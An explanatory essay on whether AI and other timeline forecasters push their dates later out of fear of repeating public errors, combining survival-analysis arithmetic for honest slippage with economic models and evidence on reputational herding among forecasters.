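# Whether experts' timeline forecasts are shaped by the fear of repeating past wrong predictions

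## The claim and the steps it depends on

A timeline forecast gives the year by which an event will probably happen, such as the completion of a working fusion power plant or of a machine that can do nearly any job a person can do. Researchers have published forecasts about human-level artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and several of the years they named have passed without it. An expert who still expects the event must then name a later year. The expert may have learned something about how hard the problem is, or may fear a second public error and so name a year later than the one they really expect.

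A hypothetical forecaster, Ana, said in 2015 that there was a 50% chance machines would be doing almost every paid job by 2025. When 2025 ended, people were still doing most of the work, and in 2026 she changed her date to 2036. A reader can't infer much from this change alone. Ana may be protecting her reputation, or she may have learned that the problem is harder than she thought. Any new date also had to be later than 2025, because that year had passed without the event happening.

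The miss also doesn't prove that her 2015 forecast was bad. A 50% date is about as likely to be too early as too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a survey in which Katja Grace asked AI experts to date a list of milestones. The experts were too early on six of them and too late on six. An expert with perfect judgement who publishes many 50% dates should therefore expect about half of them to pass without the event. The audience may still count each of those as a failure, and the expert's reputation depends on how the audience judges them.

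### Dates, horizons and slippage

The forecast date is the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, unless they state another probability. The horizon is the number of years from the day of the forecast to the forecast date. Slippage occurs when the forecast date moves to a later year between two forecasts of the same event. In 2015 Ana had a forecast date of 2025 and a horizon of ten years. In 2026 she named 2036, so her forecast date slipped by eleven years while her horizon stayed at ten.

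If she had named 2032, the date would still have slipped by seven years, but her horizon would have shrunk from ten years to six. In general, slippage equals the years between the two forecasts plus the change in the horizon. That gives 11 − 4 = 7 years for 2032 and 11 + 10 = 21 years for a much more pessimistic 2046. So someone who has "pushed back" a date has not necessarily become more pessimistic. Part of the movement may be expected slippage, which an honest forecaster shows only because time has passed without the event.

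Real records are harder to interpret. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced the forecasts of the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970 his central guess moved back by sixteen years, and his horizon grew from sixteen years to twenty-four. Good was not reacting to a missed date of his own, although the pattern looks like that, because in 1970 the year 1978 was still eight years away. He had also changed his description of the event.

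The predicted time until AI arrives can also stay constant without anyone revising a forecast. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* tested the folk belief that AI is always 15 to 25 years away and found support for it in a collection of predictions. If forecasters in every decade say "twenty years", the predicted date gets one year later each year. But most of that change could come from new people making their first forecasts, with no past error to regret.

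### Four things that must all be true

The reputational hypothesis is that fear of repeating a public error, and not new knowledge, explains why a forecaster's next date is as late as it is. It holds only if each of the following holds:

1. People notice the miss.
2. The miss costs the forecaster something, or the forecaster fears that it will.
3. The forecaster changes the reported forecast, and not only the belief behind it.
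4. The change is toward a later date.

This claim is more demanding than it sounds because all four items must be true, and each could be false for ordinary reasons. Someone who thinks each item is 80% likely, given that the ones before it are true, should put the probability of the whole claim at about 41% (0.8⁴).

The first step is that someone notices the forecast was wrong. In *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 forecasting experts from universities and industry about the harm forecasts can do. They tentatively suggest that much information about forecasts stays inside organisations, where outsiders cannot easily contest its accuracy. Public statements about AI are easier to check, at least when the speaker gave a year and described the event clearly enough for others to agree that it has not happened.

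Even a visible miss may do little harm to a forecaster's reputation if it comes late enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that twenty years may be close to what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits the reputational risk of a bold prediction. Carrigan (2023) quotes the passage in *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change*. If Bostrom is right, many forecasters who give distant dates will retire before their predictions can be checked, and one who has already been embarrassed by a short-term forecast has a reason to choose a date after retirement.

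Forecasters can also fear for their reputations before they have made a wrong prediction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a prominent critic of claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, is close. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he accuses people who warned of imminent AGI of drowning out calmer predictions and making AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. A forecaster who reads this may hesitate to publish an early date out of concern for their reputation rather than fear of repeating a past error.

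Concern for reputation does not by itself favour later dates. The economists Prendergast and Stole modelled an expert who wants to look talented. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of such models, explains that a more able expert's beliefs vary more, so an expert can appear able by exaggerating. If Ana's private evidence pointed to an earlier year than people expected, this motive would lead her to report a still earlier one. Concern for reputation can also keep a forecast unchanged. In the model in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025), a forecaster may stick to her original view despite contrary evidence, because her consistency can make her look like a good judge. Ana might have begun in 2022 to doubt her forecast of 2025 and kept repeating it for that reason. Reputation favours later dates only under a further assumption, such as an asymmetric loss, where an error in one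 direction harms the forecaster more than an equal error in the other.

### The honest forecast and the reported forecast

A forecaster's honest forecast is what they believe given all the evidence they have, and their reported forecast is what they say or publish. Only a gap between the two is reputational distortion, so the claim requires that the forecaster change the report and not only the belief. This requirement is the easiest one to overlook in discussions of slipping dates.

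Suppose that in 2026 Ana privately expects 2032 but publishes 2036 because she fears another embarrassment. Her published date is now eleven years later than in her first forecast. Seven of those years reflect a change in her belief, and four are distortion. If she instead expects 2036 and publishes 2036, the date has moved just as far but there is no distortion, even if the failure of her first forecast made her reconsider. Forecasters should learn from their misses. In an intermediate case, embarrassment makes her sincerely believe a later date than her evidence supports. Her belief is then flawed, but she reports it faithfully, so it would be wrong to accuse her of hedging.

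Outsiders can rarely tell when a forecast differs from what the forecaster believes, because they rarely know what the forecaster believes. One exception comes from CSET-Foretell, a forecasting platform that awarded points to its users. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reproduces a comment by a user in the top 1% of its forecasters, on a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook before January 20, 2025. He noted that he would earn a lot of points if the answer was yes, while a no could probably come only in five years, when he would no longer care about his predictions there. The paper treats this as a case of a forecaster who had stopped reporting his true probabilities. A single comment about points on a website doesn't show how common the practice is. But the incentive he described was to overstate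 the chance that the event would happen within the period, whereas a forecaster made cautious by a past wrong prediction would do the opposite.

The ambiguity is usually worse in historical sources. Muehlhauser writes that after about 1973 many AI experts "learned from the failure" of the field's earlier optimism, which implies that their beliefs changed. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, writes that researchers seem to have "learned to guard against exaggerating", which they could have done by saying less while believing the same thing.

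### Other reasons for a date to slip

At least five explanations compete with fear for reputation, and more than one may apply to the same forecaster:

- Time has passed without the event, and the date has moved for that reason alone.
- The forecaster has learned something real about how hard the problem is.
- The definition of the event has changed between the two forecasts.
- Different people are answering.
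- Incentives that favour early dates made the first forecast too early, and the later date is nearer to what the forecaster believed all along.

Some wrong predictions should change a forecaster's views more than others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) on which models scored lower than forecasters had expected. It concludes that forecasters as a group should not change their views much, since the shortfall might be due to chance. But individual forecasters started from different beliefs. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly machines that do nearly all human tasks at least as well as people, before 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks. The same low score could therefore be a good reason for one forecaster to change their predicted date for HLMI but not for another.

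Changes of definition are easy to overlook because the label often stays the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the answers of 296 machine-learning researchers with those from a 2016 survey, and uses "HLMI" for both human-level and high-level machine intelligence, specifying which is meant only when it compares the two. The same problem arises in interviews. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, describes how two researchers answered one interviewer's question about human-level AI. Pei Wang took it to mean a system that processes information by roughly the same principles as people do. Nils Nilsson replaced it with a question about when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. People also use "predict" differently, since one person gives the year when the event becomes more likely than not and another gives the year when it seems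 almost certain. If Ana meant the former in 2015 and the latter in 2026, her date could move back by decades even if she hadn't changed her mind.

People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field, according to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, so experts as a group probably give dates that are too early, perhaps by decades. A later survey of a less optimistic group will therefore have a later average date, even if nobody has changed their forecast.

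AI Impacts judges that the predictions people volunteer and others record are biased toward early dates, by less than a decade. The only other plausible substantial bias it knows of is the selection of optimists, which also makes forecasts earlier. This is some reason to doubt that AI forecasters give much later dates to protect their reputations. The reason is weak because the figures are the group's own rough guesses and concern predictions in general, while the hypothesis concerns only forecasts that people make after their own earlier date has failed.

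### Why a user of forecasts should care

People plan around these dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord chooses to forecast when AI will bring civilisational change because that point matters most for strategies and careers. He reasons that many plans need to produce results before then, and that later ones are likely to be seriously disrupted. A four-year distortion in Ana's date could change whether someone starts a long training course or a ten-year research programme.

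A reader who knew that Ana adds four years for safety could subtract them and recover 2032, but a bias like this is hard to know. *Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (2026) models customers who must work out the persistent bias of an unfamiliar source. Someone who sees both the raw signal and the reported forecast can calculate the bias directly, but Ana's readers see only the report. In a simpler case that the paper uses for comparison, the report is the true value plus the bias plus random noise, and one report adds q/(1 + q) to the precision of a reader's estimate of the bias, where q is the precision of the source's evidence. This gain stays below 1 however good the evidence becomes, because the reader doesn't know the true value either and so can't tell whether a surprising report comes from bias or from a surprising true value.

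Correcting a forecast for caution that isn't there also distorts it. If Ana believes 2036 because eleven more years of work taught her where the obstacles lie, a reader who subtracts four years "for caution" and plans for 2032 discards part of what she learned. Before subtracting anything, the reader would need some idea of how far Ana's date should have moved if she had been honest throughout.

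## How far an honest forecast date moves when nothing has happened

How far Ana's date should have moved depends on what she believed in 2015 about years other than 2025. Two people can both give an event a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years, even if one thinks it could come in any year and the other thinks it almost certainly won't come in the next ten. If ten years pass without the event and neither learns anything else, they should move their dates by very different amounts.

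### Conditioning on survival

The hazard rate is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) introduces the idea with the example of a cancer patient who has gone a year since treatment without a relapse and wants to know how likely one is in the next month. The doctor's estimate from the day of treatment can't be used directly, because it included the chance of a relapse in the first year, and the patient now knows that none occurred.

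A forecaster starts by spreading her probability over all future years. If ten years pass without the event, she must remove the probability she gave to those years and scale up the rest until it adds to 100% again. Statisticians call this conditioning on survival, where "survival" means only that the event has not happened. Her new forecast date is the year that divides the remaining probability in half.

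Let S(t) be her original estimate of the chance that the wait lasts longer than t years. After t₀ years without the event, she should put the chance of waiting past a later time t₁ at S(t₁)/S(t₀). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives this rule alongside the formal definition of the hazard rate. After ten years without the event, her new forecast date is therefore the time m at which S(m) equals half of S(10). This update by itself can never make the date earlier, because it rules out only the early years.

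### Three beliefs with the same date

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the hazard rate and thinks it never changes, perhaps because she is waiting for a lucky discovery that somebody is as likely to make this year as any other. If she gives it a 50% chance within 25 years, the probability that it has not happened by year t is S(t) = 2^(−t/25), which means a chance of about 2.7% in each year that it is still to come. After ten years without the discovery, she still gives it a 50% chance within the next 25 years, so her date moves from year 25 to year 35. Only a constant hazard rate is memoryless in this way.

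Now suppose her belief is bell-shaped, with a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of 10, as it might be for a large engineering project with a known list of tasks. She gave the first ten years only a 6.7% chance, so she has little probability to remove when they pass without the event. Half of the remaining 93.3% is 46.7%, and the original curve has that much probability beyond year 25.8. Her date slips by about ten months, and her horizon shrinks from 25 years to just under 16. The hazard rate here rises steeply, from about 0.2% a year at the start to 8% a year at year 25. If the event still doesn't come, her date slips by about three more years in the second decade and six in the third.

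An honest forecast date moves the most when the forecaster thinks the chance of a solution is the same every year but doesn't know what it is. The problem might be easy, with a 10% chance of a solution each year, or hard, with a 0.1% chance. Each year without a solution is evidence that it is hard, so she becomes more pessimistic about the years ahead, and her forecast date moves later by more than the year that has passed.

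The usual way to write down her uncertainty is a gamma distribution over the hazard rate h. It has a shape a and a rate b, and gives each value of h a weight proportional to h^(a−1)e^(−bh). Her average hazard is a/b, and a smaller a means that she is less sure of it. If h were known, the chance of waiting more than t years would be e^(−ht). Averaging that over the gamma distribution gives

S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a.

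Setting this equal to one half gives a median wait of b(2^(1/a) − 1) years. When a year passes without the event, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each h by e^(−h), the chance of such a year. The result is another gamma distribution with the same a and with b + 1 in place of b. The median wait therefore grows by 2^(1/a) − 1 years. Because that wait now starts a year later, the forecast date moves later by 2^(1/a) years for every year that passes. With a = 1 and b = 25, the median wait is 25 years at first and 35 years a decade later, so the forecast date moves from year 25 to year 45.

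| Belief at the start (50% by year 25) | Chance of arrival within ten years | Forecast date after ten years without the event | Slippage | Chance of arrival by year 25, judged at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, standard deviation 10 | 7% | year 25.8 | 0.8 years | 46% |
| Constant known hazard | 24% | year 35 | 10 years | 34% |
| Unknown hazard, a = 1 | 29% | year 45 | 20 years | 30% |

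The forecaster whose date slips most also assigned the highest probability to the early years. Her first forecast was the least confident of the three, so her twenty years of slippage are not a correction for overconfidence.

### "Always 25 years away"

If an event has a known chance of happening each year, and that chance never changes, a forecaster whose median estimate is 25 years is right to keep answering "25 years" until the event happens. A long run of such answers does not prove her wrong. Even if her estimate is correct, there is a 25% chance that she will still be giving the same answer fifty years later.

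An honest forecast date can also slip faster. At a = 1, it slips two years for every year that passes, the same rate at which I. J. Good's date moved between 1962 and 1970. At a = 1/2, it slips four years per year. As a grows, the forecaster becomes more certain of the hazard, and the rate falls toward one year per year, as in the constant case.

The same arithmetic applies to Ana's forecasts. With a constant known hazard, her ten-year horizon stays the same, so her honest date in 2026 is 2036, which is the date she published. With an unknown hazard and a = 1, her honest date is 2047, so 2036 would be surprisingly early. With a bell-shaped belief (mean 10 years, standard deviation 4), it is about 2028, so about eight years of her slippage need another explanation. Her two published dates are consistent with all three accounts.

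People with no reputation at stake also predict later dates as they wait. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) asked undergraduates to guess how long something would last in total from how long it had lasted so far. It also worked out the best guess for three kinds of quantity, which behave much like the three beliefs above. For bell-shaped quantities such as human life spans, the best guess barely moves at first, so about 75 years is reasonable for both a man of 18 and a man of 51. For quantities such as the terms of US representatives, the best guess is the time so far plus a constant. For quantities that follow a power law, with many short cases and a few enormous ones, the best guess is a fixed multiple of the time so far.

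One question was about a caller on hold to a box office. The power law that best fitted the students' answers had an exponent of 2.43, which implies that they multiplied the time already spent by about 1.33 to predict the total wait. Each extra minute on hold made the predicted end of the wait a minute and twenty seconds later.

The parallel with expert forecasts is not exact. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that the observer arrives at a random moment in the wait, whereas an AI forecaster has usually been watching since the first forecast. Each student also saw only one waiting time, so nobody revised a prediction. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, in a reply also titled *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, object that the near-perfect predictions are averages over many people, who may each have used cruder rules. Similarly, the median date in a survey of experts might move later at a sensible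 rate even if few respondents reason sensibly.

### Forecasts of AI from time without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, applies this kind of reasoning to AGI at length. He asks what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and had since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody had built AGI.

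The simplest approach is to treat each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success and apply Laplace's rule of succession, which is where Epoch AI's explanation of Davidson's report starts. The rule gives every possible value of that chance equal weight before the first trial, so after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years by 2020, that is 1/66, which implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, even though people knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

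His repair introduces two numbers. The first is the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N. The second, v, which he calls the number of virtual successes, measures how firmly the forecaster holds to that first estimate. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). This is the discrete form of the gamma formula, with v replacing a and vN replacing b.

He illustrates the formula with a traveller in an unfamiliar country who has seen no rain for ten days. If v is 1 and the traveller initially gave rain a 1 in 50 chance each day, the median wait was 49 days on arrival and is 59 days now. Because ten days have also passed, the median forecast for the date of the first rain is now twenty days later than it was on arrival.

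Davidson's choice of v affects how far a forecast date should slip. He considers someone who starts with a 1 in 100 chance per year and then sees a hundred years of failure. With v = 10 the chance falls only to 1 in 110, which he finds too small a change, and with v = 0.1 it falls to 1 in 1,100, which he finds much too large. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. In the gamma formula, those values make an honest date slip by two to four years for each year without success. He also rejects a constant known hazard, because a forecaster who held to one would think AGI no less likely next year after 10,000 years of failed effort. These are judgements about which updates look reasonable, and Davidson presents them that way. If he is right, an honest forecaster with no other evidence should push the date back by more than a year for each year that passes without success.

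His figures also show that a date can greatly exaggerate a change of mind. If we assume one virtual success and a starting chance of 1 in 300 per year, which is close to his preferred value when a trial is a calendar year, the 64 failures up to 2020 lower the annual chance only to 1 in 364. But over those 64 years the median date moves 128 years later, from 2255 to 2383.

Fallenstein and Mennen took a similar approach earlier. *New Paper*, a 2013 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes their attempt to forecast when people will know how much more progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI itself will arrive. They argue for a Pareto distribution, a power law in which the median wait is proportional to the time already spent. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long the detectable technology of other civilisations might last, gives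 the corresponding rule for lifetimes, in which expected remaining life is a constant multiple of present age.

Davidson accepts the Pareto distribution as an approximation after many years of failure, but not near the start, because it would make success as likely in the one year after a single failed year as in the thirty years after thirty failed ones. Under both models, the forecast date moves back by the same fixed number of years for each year without success. They differ only in how far away the date is at the start.

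### The chance of arrival by a fixed year

Forecast dates are awkward evidence because an honest date can slip by anywhere from almost nothing to several years for each year in which nothing happens. The probability that the event arrives by a fixed calendar year follows a much stricter rule.

Take the forecaster with a constant known hazard, who gives the event a 50% chance by year 25. At year 10, if it hasn't happened, she has fifteen years left, and the chance that it arrives in them is 1 − 2^(−15/25), or 34%. Her probability has fallen by sixteen points. This looks like a loss of confidence, but at the start there was also a 24% chance that the event would come within the first ten years, in which case her probability would have gone up to 100%. Weighting the two outcomes by how likely they were gives

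0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 34% = 50%,

which is where she started. The other two forecasters in the table come out at 50% as well, with a smaller drop and a smaller chance of early arrival for the bell-shaped belief, and a larger drop and a larger chance for the unknown hazard.

The same result holds for any numbers, because an honest probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If Ana already knew that next year she would think arrival by 2040 less likely, whatever happened in between, she should lower the figure today. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The property holds for every shape of belief and every kind of evidence, including news of progress.

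Forecast dates need not average out to the original forecast. In the constant-hazard case, there was a 76% chance that the date at year 10 would be year 35, and a 24% chance that the event would already have come, on average a little before year 5. Weighted by those chances, the dates average almost year 28, not the original 25. The mean arrival time does average out correctly, but forecasters seldom report it, and it can be infinite. This happens with an unknown hazard and a = 1, because a small chance of an extremely low hazard adds enormous waits to the mean.

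Statistical tests of honesty work better with fixed-year probabilities than with dates because of the averaging rule, but that rule applies only to averages. A single forecaster whose probability has dropped from 50% to 34% has done nothing suspicious. An honest probability can fall even further. In Davidson's model with a starting chance of 1 in 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 21% as judged in 1956 to 4% as judged in 2020. The tests also need forecasts of events that did happen. If a researcher collects forecasts only for technologies that still don't exist, every case of early arrival is left out, and the remaining probabilities will seem to fall for no good reason.

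### Progress, and a belief nobody sees

All of this assumes the forecaster learns nothing except that the event hasn't happened. Real forecasters also read papers and watch systems improve, and what they learn can cancel or reverse the slippage.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecast's drift later and its jumps earlier balance on average. In its model of AI systems that speed up AI research, improvements arrive at random, and each one makes the next come sooner. The forecaster knows the model's settings and predicts the mean time at which progress runs away to infinity. That date moves a month later for every month without an improvement, and jumps earlier when one arrives. With the paper's illustrative settings, and improvements that each double capability, the predicted date is initially 19 months away, and the first improvement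 takes 4.5 months on average. When it arrives, the date moves 4.5 months earlier, which offsets the average drift during the wait.

The calculation describes an idealised process, and Li and colleagues say their numbers are not forecasts of AI development. But it explains why steady progress need not bring a forecast date closer, since the forecaster had already expected that progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses similar reasoning about actual progress in 2025. The length of software task that AI systems could complete was doubling about every 135 days that year, against about 185 days in 2024, but the author had expected somewhat more improvement on such tasks. An honest forecast date responds to that shortfall, even though progress had sped up.

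Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI has come to AGI, and he calls this a weakness because some people consider such evidence the most important. He does account for growing effort. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is about 4% when he counts trials by calendar year, but it rises to 8% when he counts them by researcher-years and 15% by computing power, since growing effort then puts more trials in each year. A forecaster who expects effort to keep growing expects the hazard to rise, so her date should slip less than the constant-effort formulas imply.

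Expected slippage depends on the forecaster's original belief, and outsiders rarely see more of that belief than one date. Since 2^(1/a) in the gamma formula can take any value above 1, a sympathetic reader can choose a value of a that makes any slippage faster than the calendar look honest, and can explain most slower slippage with a bell curve of the right width. Griffiths and Tenenbaum infer people's beliefs about waiting times from their predictions, but they assume that people predict as well as their beliefs allow and say what they think. That assumption is what is in dispute when an expert may be protecting a reputation.

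Including a 90% date in the original forecast would help a good deal. The three forecasters who all say "50% by year 25" give very different dates for a 90% chance: about year 38 for the bell-shaped belief, year 83 for the constant hazard and year 225 for the unknown hazard with a = 1. If Ana had published her 90% date in 2015 along with her 50% date, a reader in 2026 could have ruled out at least some of the honest explanations for 2036.

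## How concern for reputation pulls forecasts toward the consensus and toward old forecasts

Ana's published date depends on her readers as well as on her beliefs. Economists have studied this influence mostly in forecasts of growth, inflation and company profits. Thousands of these forecasts exist and the outcomes are usually known within a year or two, so researchers can compare them with what happened. Concern for reputation can pull a forecast toward the consensus or toward the forecaster's own previous forecast, and either pull can make a date earlier or later.

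### An audience that works backwards

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, model a forecaster who cares only about seeming well informed. She has no stake in when the event happens or in what people do with her forecast. If her audience takes her at her word, she can seem better informed by misreporting, even though her honest forecast is her most accurate one.

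Everybody in the model, including the forecaster, has seen the same public information and expects the event around the year μ. The forecaster also has a private signal s, which stands for whatever she has found out or worked out that others haven't. The signal equals the true date plus random noise, and abler forecasters have less noise. Neither she nor her audience knows how able she is. Her forecast is a weighted average,

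f = (1 − α)μ + αs,

where α is the weight on her own signal. Let τ be the precision of the signal (one divided by the variance of its noise) and ν the precision of the public expectation. The honest weight is then τ/(τ + ν).

Suppose the consensus forecast is 2045, a forecaster's own evidence suggests 2030, and she believes that evidence deserves a weight of 0.4. Her honest forecast is 2045 − 0.4 × 15 = 2039.

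Once the event has happened, the audience will judge her ability by how close her signal was to the true date. The audience never sees her signal but can calculate it if they think she is honest. Her forecast of 2039 is six years earlier than the consensus, and six divided by 0.4 is fifteen, so her signal must have been 2030, fifteen years before the consensus. Given everything she knows, her best guess is 2039, so she expects the audience to conclude that her signal was about nine years too early.

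She would seem more accurate if people thought her signal had been 2039. To give that impression, she must publish what an honest forecaster with that signal would publish, which is 2045 − 0.4 × 6 = 2042.6. This moves her date more than three years toward the consensus and makes it less accurate. In general, the weight on her signal falls from α to α², here from 0.4 to 0.16.

Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a forecaster's incentive to move toward the consensus disappears if the audience commits in advance to scoring her only by the distance between her forecast and the outcome. It also disappears if the public has no prior expectation about the outcome.

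An audience that foresees the shading will correct for it, and she will then want to shade by a different amount, so no rule that gives every signal its own forecast is stable. In the simplest stable outcome, she can credibly tell people only whether her signal was earlier or later than the consensus. If the public expectation has a standard deviation of ten years, her two possible forecasts are "about 2040" and "about 2050". A forecaster with a signal of 2030 and another with a signal of 2044 both say 2040. This removes the bias, because 2040 is the right average for everyone who says it, but it also loses most of the detail in their signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention a report in *The Economist* that a group of London dustmen, who presumably had no forecasting reputation to protect, did surprisingly well at predicting key economic figures.

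The model assumes that the audience will eventually learn the true date. If it never did, forecasters who cared only about reputation would repeat the consensus, since any departure from it could only reveal noise in their signals (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011, *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*). The prospect of a later check weakens the pull toward the consensus but doesn't remove it. That prospect is remote for a date thirty years away, so the pull could be stronger than it is for next year's growth. Marinovic and colleagues cite a study of analysts that found more herding at longer horizons, although they link this to the scarcity of information about the distant future.

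A forecaster who knows she is good also has a motive to exaggerate, as Prendergast and Stole described. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that concern for accuracy makes forecasters cautious if they don't know their own ability, but makes them exaggerate if they know it well enough.

### Being alone and right

Forecasters also compete with each other. A newspaper that runs a forecasting contest writes about the winner, and someone who alone was right gets more attention than one of fifty people who were. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model, the forecaster closest to the truth wins a prize and shares it with anyone equally close.

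At her honest forecast of 2039, the forecaster has the best possible chance of being right. Because this is the peak of the curve, a small move away from it costs her almost nothing. But most of her rivals are nearer to 2045, so each step away from the consensus leaves fewer people to share the prize with. She therefore moves toward her private signal. When everyone does this, the weight on private signals settles at

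(√(τ² + 4τν) − τ)/2ν,

which is always greater than the honest weight. If the honest weight is 0.4, the contest weight is about 0.55, and the forecaster with a signal of 2030 publishes a date late in 2036.

Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives in one model. The forecaster gives her private signal less weight than an honest forecast would when reputation matters enough relative to the contest, and more when the contest dominates. At one mixture of the motives, the two distortions cancel and she publishes the honest forecast. So a forecaster may care about her audience even when her forecast looks honest.

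### Bunching without general lateness

The effect of concern for reputation on a forecast date depends on whether the forecaster's private evidence points to a date earlier or later than the consensus. The table gives rounded weights for a cautious, an honest and an attention-seeking forecaster, with the consensus at 2045.

| Forecaster | Weight on private signal | Forecast with a signal of 2030 | Forecast with a signal of 2060 |
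|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.2 | 2042 | 2048 |
| Honest | 0.4 | 2039 | 2051 |
| Attention-seeking | 0.6 | 2036 | 2054 |

Caution adds three years to the date of a forecaster whose evidence points to 2030 and takes three years off the date of one whose evidence points to 2060. Early and late signals are equally common in the model, so the average bias is zero. Cautious forecasters would publish dates crowded around 2045, but on average those dates would be no later than the ones they believed. Concern about reputation would make the whole field late only if something else made the model asymmetric, such as a larger penalty for dates that prove too early than for dates that prove too late.

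The basic model also does not include past errors. Suppose Ana privately expects 2032 but publishes 2036, while the consensus is 2045. She may have moved her date toward the consensus to protect her reputation, and she would have had the same reason to do so if she had never made the forecast that failed. If so, concern for her reputation distorted her published date without any fear of repeating a mistake.

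A miss could still matter because it may lower everyone's opinion, including her own, of how good her signals are. If she rightly concludes after the miss that her signals are only half as precise as she had thought, the honest weight falls from 0.4 to 0.25. With a signal of 2030, her honest forecast becomes 2041, two years later than before. The cautious forecaster in the table, who still trusts her signal but hides part of it, publishes 2042. It is therefore hard to tell from a published forecast whether a forecaster has lost confidence in her signals or is protecting her reputation.

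### Growth forecasts from 1972 to 2004

Honest forecasts bunch too, because everyone gives weight to the same public information. In the example, if the event will come in 2030, honest forecasters have signals that average 2030 but publish dates that average 2039, so as a group they are nine years late without any shading. Ottaviani and Sørensen complain that the popular press often takes errors of this kind as evidence of herding.

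Marinovic and colleagues show that an average of honest forecasts gives too much weight to public information, so a survey can lean too far toward conventional wisdom even if every respondent is honest. In the example, each forecaster is right to give the consensus a weight of 0.6 because her own signal is noisy. In a big group the noise largely cancels, so the pooled signals would justify a date close to 2030, but the average forecast stays at 2039.

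A better test is whether a forecast predicts its own error. For example, when honest forecasters say 2039, the event comes in 2039 on average, because otherwise they could have improved the forecast. Given the same evidence, attention-seekers say 2036, and the event comes on average three years later than they said, while cautious forecasters say 2042, and it comes three years earlier. Researchers can therefore estimate how much weight forecasters gave their private information without seeing it.

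Marinovic and colleagues applied this idea to 1,318 forecasts of annual growth in US gross national product, which *Business Week* magazine collected at the end of each year from 1972 to 2004. They measured how much growth varied, how much the forecasts varied, and how closely the two moved together. The forecasters' private information was poor. Its noise had about six and a half times the variance of growth itself, so an honest forecaster should have given it a weight of only 0.13. The actual weight was about 0.27, which means these economists were exaggerating. The estimated influence of reputation was so small that the researchers could not rule out zero.

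The estimate rests on assumptions that Marinovic and colleagues themselves question:

- The calculation treats growth in each year as an independent draw from the same distribution, which is doubtful for a real economy, and the statistical significance of the result depends on it.
- It assumes that forecasters never change their strategy, although their reputations change.
- It assumes that they all start from the same public expectation. If they use different economic models, some of what the method counts as exaggeration is honest disagreement.
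- People who merely overrate their own information would produce the same pattern without thinking about an audience at all.

The average forecast in this sample was also about half a percentage point below actual growth. The basic model can't explain that gap, because in it neither reputation nor competition biases forecasts on average. Batchelor (2007), in *Forecaster Behaviour and Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, also found systematic bias in private forecasts of growth and inflation for the G7 economies between 1990 and 2005, and examined whether inefficient use of information or forecasters' incentives could explain it.

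Evidence on whether stock analysts herd is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues describe two studies in which analysts gave too much weight to their private information, and a third in which share prices reacted more strongly to recommendations far from the consensus. The third result fits herding, because investors have reason to pay attention when an analyst departs from the consensus. In *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng (2020) studied a randomly assigned change that let investors get companies' mandatory disclosures faster and more cheaply. Analysts responded with forecasts that were less bold, less optimistic and more accurate. Some of their earlier boldness was probably meant to impress clients, since it fell when clients could check the facts for themselves.

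In the studies that Marinovic and colleagues review, less experienced analysts herd more, as one would expect if they still have a reputation to earn, while older and more established economists publish more extreme and less accurate forecasts. If technology forecasters behave the same way, junior researchers should be the most likely to shade their forecasts toward the consensus. The people whose missed AI dates attract attention tend to be famous, and this evidence suggests that they are at least as likely to exaggerate as to be cautious.

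### Forecasts without names

If a forecaster changes her date because readers know who she is, removing her name should change the forecast. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies each economist only by a code number. Marinovic and colleagues quote Dean Croushore, who explained in 1993 that anonymity lets participants take extreme positions they believe in without feeling pressure to conform. But he added that some economists expect people to take less care when nobody can hold them to account.

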